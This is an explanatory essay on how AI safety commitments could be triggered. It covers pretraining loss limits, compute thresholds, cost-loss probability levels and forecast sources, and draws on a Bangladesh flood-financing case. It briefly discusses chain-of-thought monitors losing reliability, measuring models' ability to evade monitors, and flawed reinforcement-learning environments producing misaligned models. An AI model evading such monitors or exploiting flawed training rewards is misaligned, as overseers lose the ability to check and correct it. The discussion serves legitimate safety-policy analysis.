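Pretraining loss was the proxy that AI companies discussed most in late 2026. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability p that the model assigned to "chocolate", and takes −ln p. This value is 0 if p is 1, 0.69 if p is one half, and 2.30 if p is one tenth. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in the test text.

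OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own source code. The table gives approximate values from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), with the abilities that Pachocki associated with each. The third column converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

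| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open problems in mathematics |
| Range that Pachocki expects next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The next limit would then apply. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full paragraph containing the proposal. Pachocki expected transformative abilities, though he did not know which, to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He did not say that the first limit should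 be set there. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. In September, Pachocki (2026) had warned in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could rely on these monitors less and less, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. Loss is therefore causally linked to one of the dangers, because the monitors become less useful as loss falls. But the milestone has no measure yet, so a drafter who adopts the proposal has a number for when to stop but none for when to resume. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubted that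 anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

The faster loss is falling, the less warning a limit gives. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months at the newer pace, but in 2.7 to 3.6 years at the older one. Someone who set a limit of 0.70 at the end of 2025, when OpenAI's loss was still about 0.9, would have expected roughly nine years to prepare.

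The bend in the trend may be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend. Critics also pointed out that companies now train more heavily on code, which would lower loss on code in particular. Ivanov's results in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* give some reassurance on this point. He measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous material for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the results hardly depended on the kind of text.

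Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their averages are 1.00 and 0.77, and a limit of 0.80 would stop only the second company. A drafter can correct this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and using the same text for every company. When Davidmanheim raised the problem, several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

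### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but gave three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The most serious is that companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. Much of the progress since 2024 came from that stage.

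*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR used to estimate Anthropic's rate of progress. The last column adds scores from the public index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index | Public index |
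|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The public index ranks the four models in the same order, and the uncertainty ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 do not overlap, so Kaplan's case doesn't depend on Anthropic's private scoring. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

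The history of OpenAI's models is an even stronger case against measuring loss. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, the public index rose from 126 to 152. Epoch AI found that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have captured almost none of this progress, whereas a panel of forecasters could have raised its estimates as soon as it saw o1.

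The other drawbacks Kaplan raised concern how companies would respond. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, he argued that a company could change its training to make loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. He said a company under a limit would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and he said there was evidence that flawed ones had contributed to recent incidents.

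Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, while scores for the best open-weight models rose by 13.3. The ratio is 52 percent (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75), so the limit could at most halve the pace. He was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially once a limit meant they could improve only through later training and more computing time per answer.

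Kaplan, whom Faisal quotes, considers loss a guide to the least that a model can do, but not to the most. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may still be capable. A drafter can let a low loss trigger the commitment without letting a high loss excuse the company from it, and can add other measures that can trigger it on their own.

Kaplan proposed three such measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. They are closer to the danger but less stable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that companies are running out of tests that can show their models are below dangerous thresholds. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no existing scale of capability has equal units, so a rise of ten points may be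 a small step in one place and a large one in another. This matters more for a trigger based on the rate of progress, because nobody can say whether progress has doubled without assuming that the units are equal. It matters less for a trigger at a fixed score, which only requires models to be ranked correctly.

### A useful limit that companies can game

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI, supports a limit on loss despite these problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They illustrated the gaming problem with a model that could be extremely capable but never outputs the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test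 text makes its average loss infinite.

An auditor would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that have an innocent explanation, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once or splitting text into tokens in an unusual way. They want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Even so, they consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because loss is at least a concrete number.

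Larsen and colleagues also describe an overhang, in which researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that their company could not yet use. If the limit ended or a company broke it, the company could apply all of them at once and return close to its earlier trend. Anyone who stole the algorithms could use them at any time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays a similar concern from Anthropic, that companies could spend the intervening time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues still prefer the delay, since an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the time gained. They would be much more in favour if the limit also covered algorithmic progress. Their support was conditional on having a reasonable third party judge compliance, and Pachocki had not specified who that would be.

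### Why training compute is a weaker proxy

Lawmakers have tended to base triggers on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute is easier to check than loss, because auditors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. It also gives more warning, because a company knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use.

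But a fixed amount of compute produces better models as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 10²⁶ operations achieve as much after two years as 9 × 10²⁶ did at the start. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A trigger set at 10²⁶ operations would have missed them.

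The error grows when AI speeds up AI research. In the example from Anthropic's policy, doubling progress with normal growth in compute requires algorithms to improve 27-fold in a year. A company that stayed at the 10²⁶ limit could then train a model that would have needed 27 × 10²⁶ operations a year earlier. A compute trigger is therefore least reliable in the situation that worries drafters most. Loss is better in this respect because it falls when pretraining algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss for this reason. Compute's one advantage is that a drafter can count the operations used in reinforcement learning, a stage that loss does not measure.

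### OpenAI's two-year clause, rewritten

The three versions below are more precise forms of the Charter's suggested trigger, a better-than-even chance that a rival will build AGI within two years. None includes a test of whether the rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", so somebody would still have to judge that.

The event version uses a test of paid work, to match the Charter's definition of AGI:

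> OpenAI will assist another developer if that developer's best model completes at least half of a secret set of 1,000 paid tasks better than the professionals who first did them, and no OpenAI model has done so. A named independent laboratory chooses the tasks from all occupations in proportion to wages. It runs the test on 1 March and 1 September and publishes the results within 30 days. The condition counts as unmet if the other developer refuses access, and as met if OpenAI refuses access or stops funding the test.

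The rule for missing data penalises whichever company withholds it. Otherwise, a rival could trigger the clause by hiding its model, or OpenAI could avoid it by cancelling the test. This version's main fault is that it fires late. A rival that passes has already built something close to AGI, so the two years of warning are gone and OpenAI's help is of little use. A lower pass mark of one-fifth would trigger the clause sooner, but forecasters would have to estimate how much sooner. The test could also raise a false alarm, because it leaves out work that nobody can package as a separate task, such as running a team.

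A proxy version could use the loss of each company's base model, which is the model as it stands after pretraining:

> OpenAI will assist another developer if that developer's best base model has a loss per character below L on a shared collection of new, unpublished text, and a lower loss than any OpenAI base model. L is equivalent to 0.68 on OpenAI's present scale. An auditor with access to both companies measures loss on the last day of each quarter. If the other developer refuses access, the auditor uses that developer's last measured loss. If OpenAI refuses access, the condition counts as met.

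Nobody knows whether a model with a loss of 0.68 is two years from AGI, so this version could fire much too early. It could also fail to fire if the rival relied on reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o3. Gaming is less of a problem than under Pachocki's limits, because a rival that wants OpenAI's help has to show a low loss, which is hard to fake on text it has never seen. But OpenAI could avoid the trigger by lowering its own loss faster, so the clause would encourage the race it is supposed to end.

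The forecast version stays closest to the original:

> OpenAI will assist another developer if the median estimate of a named panel of nine forecasters is that the developer has more than a 50 percent chance of passing the paid-work test within two years and before OpenAI, assuming OpenAI keeps competing. The panel publishes its estimates on 1 March and 1 September. If fewer than six members reply, the previous median stands for six months. If fewer than six reply the next time as well, the condition counts as met.

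This version keeps the two years of warning and settles a case the Charter leaves open, in which the rival's chance is 55 percent and OpenAI's is 60 percent. The panel has to estimate how likely the rival is to succeed first, and in this case the answer will probably be below one half. The Charter's failure to justify the choice of 50 percent is a separate problem. The panel would also depend on whatever evidence the companies chose to show it, and its members could be wrong in the same direction.

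It would also fail in a close race between several companies. If OpenAI and two rivals each have a 30 percent chance of getting there first within two years, the chance that one of them succeeds is 90 percent, but the clause doesn't apply because neither rival is near 50 percent. A drafter could instead apply the threshold to the rivals' combined chance, which is 60 percent in this example, but would then need a rule for which rival OpenAI should assist.

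## Setting the probability level and the standard of proof

OpenAI did not explain why it suggested a better-than-even chance in its Charter rather than, say, one in ten. A drafter can derive the probability level from how burdensome the consequence would be and how much harm it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting costs C, that the feared event would cause a loss L, and that acting would prevent a share r of that loss. Let p be the probability of the event if the bound party does nothing. The expected loss is then pL. A party that acts pays C whether or not the event happens, and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. Acting is cheaper if

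C + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C/(rL).

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. If C = 2, L = 100 and r = 0.5, the level is 2/50, or 4 percent. A party that acts whenever the probability is exactly 4 percent can expect 24 false alarms for every real danger. Acting all 25 times costs 50, and acting on the real danger saves 50, so the party breaks even.

A level of 50 percent is correct only if acting costs half as much as the harm it prevents, which in this example means a C of 25. OpenAI's clause may come close to meeting this condition, because giving up its own attempt to build AGI would be extremely expensive. Better security or a short delay costs much less, and a company that waits for a better-than-even chance before taking either step will usually wait too long. Anthropic's precautions against biological weapons fit the rule, because cheap safeguards are worth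 adopting even when the probability of harm is low.

People who disagree about p usually disagree about L and r too, and the level is very sensitive to both.

| Assumption | C | L | r | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Loss ten times larger | 2 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Loss ten times smaller | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Acting prevents a tenth as much | 2 | 100 | 0.05 | 40% |
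| Loss ten times smaller, and acting prevents only 10% of it | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | Above 100%, so never act |

The value of r is especially contentious for a pause. Someone who expects rivals to carry on will put r near zero and conclude that pausing alone is never worthwhile, even if the danger is almost certain. L also depends on whose losses count. If society's probability level is 4 percent, the level for a company that would bear only a tenth of the harm is 40 percent. And if L is human extinction, some people will put it so high that any probability justifies any cost, and the rule is then no longer useful.

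These disputes leave a range of possible levels, but the parties still agree on whether to act when a forecast falls outside it. Suppose they agree that C is 2, but their values for L run from 50 to 400 and their values for r from 0.25 to 0.5. The level then lies between 1 and 16 percent. All of them would act on a forecast of 30 percent, and none would act on a forecast of 0.5 percent. If the drafter publishes the assumed C, L and r, critics can see which of the three they dispute.

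### Allowing for lead time

A probability needs a period, and the lead time is the natural one to start from. Suppose safeguards take 12 months to build and the forecasters' median date for the danger is 24 months away. Suppose also that the hazard is constant, which means that the danger is equally likely to arrive in any month if it has not arrived before. The chance that it arrives within t months is then

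1 − (1/2)^(t/24),

or about 29 percent for 12 months. A trigger set at 20 percent over the lead time fires now, although the median is still two years away. It would have fired as soon as the median fell to about 37 months.

This result depends on the hazard being constant. If forecasters instead expect the danger at around 24 months, with a bell-shaped spread whose standard deviation is six months, the chance that it arrives within 12 months is only about 2 percent. The same trigger would then fire about seven months from now. The drafter should ask forecasters directly for the probability that the danger will arrive within the lead time, because a median alone is not enough to apply the trigger.

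The 29 percent is also the chance that safeguards begun today will be finished too late. Starting now rather than at the next review in six months helps only if arrival falls between month 12 and month 18, which has a probability of 11 percent under the constant hazard. With L = 100 and r = 0.5, starting now saves 5.6 on average and costs at most 2 more than waiting, so the decider should start now.

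Drafters can gain time by asking for forecasts with longer lead times, but those are less reliable. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) surveyed and interviewed practitioners of disaster finance and identified three main trade-offs in designing disaster finance schemes: between confidence and lead time, between accuracy and simplicity, and between adaptability and consistency.

### Three standards of proof applied to one estimate

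Most commitments state the required probability in words, as a standard of proof for how sure the decider must be, from "cannot be ruled out" to "clearly shown". Bot Mutiny reported METR's main estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated as 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With a threshold of 2, this estimate shows how much the choice of standard matters. The last column of the table gives the lowest estimate that would trigger the commitment under each standard if the interval kept the same proportions.

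| Standard of proof | Test | Result | Fires from an estimate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be ruled out | The top of the interval is above 2 | Fires | 1.36 |
| More likely than not | The chance of exceeding 2 is above one half | Close to a coin toss | 1.85 to 2 |
| Clearly shown | The bottom of the interval is above 2 | Does not fire | 2.53 |

The middle result is unclear because the interval is lopsided. The chance of exceeding 2 is about 40 percent on a bell curve centred on 1.9, but about 56 percent on one centred on 2.05, the middle of the interval measured in ratios. The other two results don't depend on which curve is used. Under the cost-loss rule, "cannot be ruled out" here means a probability level of about 2.5 percent, which suits a consequence that imposes little burden, and "clearly shown" means about 97.5 percent. The stricter standard, "clearly shown", makes sense only if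 the burden of acting is almost as great as the harm it prevents.

These calculations treat a confidence interval as a probability distribution, which is reasonable only for someone who had no strong view beforehand. They also ignore the policy's other conditions, such as the link to automation. Most importantly, the interval covers only the statistical error within one method of analysis. Thompson and Gibbins, writing about disaster finance, similarly distinguish the uncertainty that a forecast quantifies from the possibility that the forecasting model is wrong. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods. With that range, the "cannot be ruled out" standard is still met and the "clearly shown" standard still isn't. The answer under "more likely than not" becomes a clear no if the decider prefers METR's figure of 1.4, which includes models from all developers.

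The standard would also have affected when the commitment was triggered. In its private August report, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic put the factor just below 2 but considered a higher one plausible. The lowest standard would therefore have triggered the commitment in the summer, months before Anthropic's finding, but "more likely than not" would not have.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. If Anthropic had needed to prove safety from that report alone, it would have failed and the consequence would have followed. But nothing would have happened if critics had needed to prove danger, because METR had not shown that the risk was high. If a commitment sets a standard of proof but doesn't assign the burden, whoever judges it can choose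 either outcome when the evidence is thin.

### Preparing first and acting later

A low level brings many false alarms, and a drafter can make them cheaper by splitting the consequence in two. Suppose that the full cost of 2 consists of 0.2 for preparation and 1.8 for the main step, and that the forecast stands at 10 percent. A single trigger at 4 percent makes the bound party spend the whole 2 at once, and nine times out of ten it will do so needlessly. With two stages it spends 0.2 on preparation and waits for better evidence. Say that this evidence will raise the probability to 40 percent in one case out of four and lower it to zero in the others. The expected cost is then

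0.2 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.65.

The bound party takes the main step needlessly in 15 cases out of 100 instead of 90, and still takes it in all ten cases where the danger is real. The method works only if the party can finish the main step in time after the second trigger, so preparation should include whatever takes longest.

A second refinement is to set a lower probability for lifting a pause than for starting one. Forecasts fluctuate even when nothing important has changed. If the underlying estimate is 20 percent and each review varies around it by about three percentage points, about half of all reviews will meet a single trigger of 20 percent, and the company will keep starting and lifting the same pause. If it starts the pause at 20 percent but lifts it only below 10, random variation will almost never end the pause. The disadvantage is that the company must stay paused at 12 percent, which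 is too low to start a pause, and knowing this may make it more reluctant to pause at all. The gap should therefore be wide enough to absorb ordinary variation in the forecast, but not much wider.

### Flood money in Bangladesh

Humanitarian agencies already release money in response to forecasts, a practice they call anticipatory action or forecast-based financing. A 2020 pilot on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh used two stages. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), the plan United Nations officials approved on 26 June, set aside $5.34 million from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF).

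The first trigger used either the Global Flood Awareness System, which combines weather forecasts with a model of river flow, or a Bangladeshi 15-day forecast. It would fire if either forecast gave, ten days ahead, a more than 50 percent chance that the flow at the Bahadurabad gauging station would pass 100,000 cubic metres a second over a period of three days. A flow that large occurs about once in five years. Agencies could then begin preparing, for example by checking lists of recipients. The second trigger used a five-day forecast from the national flood centre, which gives a single water level and no probability. It would fire if that level was at least 0.85 metres above the official danger mark. If it had not fired by 31 October, the agencies would have to return any unspent money.

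Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, explains why the trigger was set at 0.85 metres above the danger mark. Severe harm begins at about one metre, when water enters people's houses, but the five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the designers lowered the trigger by 15 centimetres. In effect, they relaxed the standard of proof so that an ordinary forecasting error would be less likely to make the trigger miss a severe flood.

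The first trigger fired on Saturday 4 July. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, a UN office, puts the forecast at a greater than 50 percent chance of severe flooding between 14 and 16 July. Hassan puts it at 50 percent, which would not strictly satisfy a trigger worded "more than 50% likely". The national centre's five-day forecast that day showed the water falling. CERF nevertheless launched the allocation within four hours, its fastest ever, and the World Food Programme (WFP) reports that CERF released $5.2 million. The second trigger fired on 11 July, with a forecast that the river would pass the level on 15 July. The river passed it on 14 July.

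The river had already risen above the same level on 29 June, but only for 39 hours. The agencies required a forecast that it would stay above that level for 72 hours, so this peak did not count.

WFP sent 4,500 taka, about $53, to 23,434 households. More than half received it on 14 July, and the average household received it a week before flooding peaked locally. For the previous severe flood, in 2019, CERF-funded cash arrived about 100 days after the peak. WFP had planned to pay 61,500 households, but it managed to phone only 38,000 and could pay only those with an active account at one mobile-payment company, bKash. Across all agencies and types of aid, Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response* counts 321,715 people reached directly, compared with 390,000 planned.

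### What the early cash achieved

In *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) compared 6,803 households that WFP had selected for cash with 2,235 that were on the same lists but had no working bKash account. They interviewed both groups by phone ten to twelve weeks later. Among households with children, 84 percent of those selected for cash had given the children three meals the previous day, compared with 80 percent in the other group. Life satisfaction on a ten-point scale averaged about 2.4 in the households selected for cash and 2.0 in the others. The households selected for cash had also taken more precautions before the flood and were 23 percent more likely to have moved their livestock to safety. In a smaller survey after five months, 29 percent of the households without cash recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood, compared with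 about 11 percent of those with cash. By then the two groups no longer differed in children's meals or life satisfaction, though adults in households selected for cash were eating better.

The agencies did not assign the cash at random, and the recipients had slightly more schooling. The results held up when the researchers allowed for this, so the cash probably helped. But Pople and colleagues compared early cash with no cash, so they could not tell whether the same money would have done less good if it had arrived just after the flood. They also looked for an effect of receiving it one day earlier, but the small gains they found were no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing many outcomes. The evidence supports paying people quickly in a flood, but it does not yet show how much the forecast added.

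*Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* also notes that a false alarm would still have sent money to poor families, who would have gained something from it. This lowers the net cost of acting in vain, which under the cost-loss rule is a reason to set the level below 50 percent. The paper contains no calculation to support the 50 percent level.

### How often the flood triggers would have been wrong

Hassan tested the Bangladeshi triggers against records going back to 1987. The first trigger was met five times. The second followed in 1988 and 2019, but 1995, 2003 and 2004 were false alarms. The second trigger was also met without the first in 2013, 2016 and 2017. The first stage therefore gave a false alarm three times out of five and missed three of the five floods that met the second trigger. With so few cases, the true share of first-stage warnings that are followed by the second trigger could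 be anywhere from 5 to 85 percent. Hassan also appears to have used reconstructed river flows, not forecasts issued ten days ahead, so the real error rate may be higher.

The designers reduced the harm from both kinds of error. After a first-stage false alarm, the agencies would lose only what they had spent on preparation. After a first-stage miss, the second trigger could still release the money on its own, but the Red Cross would have had to drop its part of the programme, which needed the full ten days.

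A fixed level can also become outdated. Hassan reports that the river passed the second trigger's level in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020, though the designers had meant that level to mark an extreme event. He suggests climate change and silting of the channel as possible reasons. If this continues, the fund will pay for floods that have become normal.

The agencies wanted more time after 2020, and by 2023 the scheme had a readiness trigger 15 days ahead (CERF, 2023). CERF now releases money only at the second trigger, five days ahead, so a false alarm at the first stage no longer releases any. Daily Sun's *UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh* (2024) reports a second activation in July 2024. Nobody has yet worked out the right probability level for such schemes from their full costs. Anticipation Hub's *Beyond 'Does it work?'* reports that practitioners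 are still asking what the break-even activation rate is once forecasting, readiness and coordination are counted.

### Numerical risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of numerical risk limits in other industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Under this approach, C affects how far the operator must reduce the risk but cannot override the upper limit.

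Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies define similar thresholds, such as a limit on how many percentage points a system may add to the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. They don't specify the numbers, and other industries offer little guidance. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

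One argument for a risk threshold is that it refers directly to the harm society might suffer, whereas a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Another is that it makes a company decide what risk it will accept before it sees the result, because afterwards the company has a strong incentive to find the result acceptable. A numerical threshold also lets a company be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may carry very different risks. But the number means little until the drafter defines the baseline. If each company counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals are expected to cause, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

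Their main reason for not relying on such thresholds yet is that AI risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds because the tests for them are more dependable. Capability tests have become less dependable since 2024, as Anthropic's zone of ambiguity shows, so this part of their argument is now weaker.

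The roughness of an estimate is also a poor reason, on its own, for inaction. Suppose an assessor's best estimate is 3 percent, just under the 4 percent level that triggers action, but it could easily be ten times too high or too low, giving a plausible range of 0.3 to 30 percent. If errors in either direction are equally likely, the average over that range is about 6 percent, because the high values raise it more than the low ones reduce it. The cost-loss rule uses the average, so it favours acting. The weakness of this argument is that the average depends mostly on the top of the range, which assessors know least about.

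Bias is harder to deal with than imprecision, since a company that wants to proceed can choose the low end of a wide range and still sound reasonable. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate each step towards a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no one person controls the result. But the estimates are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If five assessors are each too low by a factor of two, the combined figure is too low by a factor of 32.

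Koessler and colleagues also suggest attaching milder consequences to a risk threshold, such as telling the board or the regulator, or running more thorough tests. A rough estimate can be good enough for these. If notifying a regulator costs 0.1 and would halve a loss of 100, the cost-loss level is 0.2 percent. The assessor's whole range, from 0.3 to 30 percent, lies above that level, so the company should notify the regulator even if the estimate is ten times too high.

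## Obtaining a forecast that can be relied on

A drafter who chooses a forecast trigger must also decide whose forecast counts. The candidates are the bound party's own staff, a panel of experts, forecasters chosen for their past accuracy, a prediction market, and AI systems built to forecast. Most of them have underestimated how fast AI would progress. The usual ways of rewarding accuracy also work badly when the forecast determines what the bound party does.

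### Whom to ask

The bound party's staff can answer within days at almost no extra cost, and they know about models that nobody outside has seen. Mowshowitz reports that in late September 2026 the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, while Greenblatt, an outsider, had expected at most 1.3 times for the year. But staff may prefer a convenient answer, as governments do when they forecast their own budgets. Even honest staff may not know the answer. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May, partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

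The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, already runs a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys them about once a month, and each round takes three to four weeks. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the result depends heavily on who sits on the panel. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo gives the same event more than 50 percent. A trigger set at 50 percent would fire if the panel's members shared Kokotajlo's view, but not if they shared Erdil's.

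Eminent experts may also be reluctant to give numbers. Philip Tetlock told a conference at Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that high-status forecasters risk their standing if they do, and that phrases such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. A clause should therefore require a number, and the question has to be exact. LEAP defines the arrival of AGI as the moment when more than half of its panellists agree that AGI exists, which lets people forecast something that no test can settle. But the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel because it had misframed a question of this type. A forecast that 30 percent of experts will agree with a statement is different from a 30 percent chance that the statement is true.

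Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), hiring a team of them takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. They may be no more accurate than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that 169 people had answered in 2022, and found that both groups did equally well overall.

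Experts and superforecasters have disagreed about whether AI research will accelerate. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether the pace of AI progress would at least triple over some two-year period before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent, so a commitment triggered at 10 percent would have taken effect under the experts' forecast but not the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their medians were 20.5 and 18 percent. A drafter could therefore schedule a new forecast for when a test shows such performance. The groups remained far apart on the harm that might follow. For each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5 percent and the experts'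 was above 18 percent. These figures are only suggestive because the survey had just 18 participants.

A prediction market produces a price at any moment, and its traders lose money when they are wrong. The price is hard to beat. ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests forecasters on future events. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 of its entrants had done worse than the market price they were shown, and that none had reliably done better. However, the questions were about general events, so these results show little about how well markets forecast AI. Markets also cover few questions, and a narrow question about a single company's research would attract few traders unless somebody paid them. For comparison, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform without trading, offers $5,000 in prizes for a four-month tournament.

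AI forecasters are the newest option. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical one as a leading model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that guides it through lengthy research. It is slower and more expensive than a chatbot but far cheaper than a human team. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, as the institute acknowledges. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the claim for this reason, though the company sells superforecasters' services.

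A more recent contest avoids the problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference far too small to be significant. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points. A clause that names AI forecasters should therefore select them by their record instead of pooling every available system. It should also exclude any system built on the bound party's own model.

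### A record of expecting too little

The most direct evidence on AI forecasts is Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Developments the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. The table combines some of Todd's results with those of two other surveys. Its LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and its last two rows from Epoch AI.

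| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
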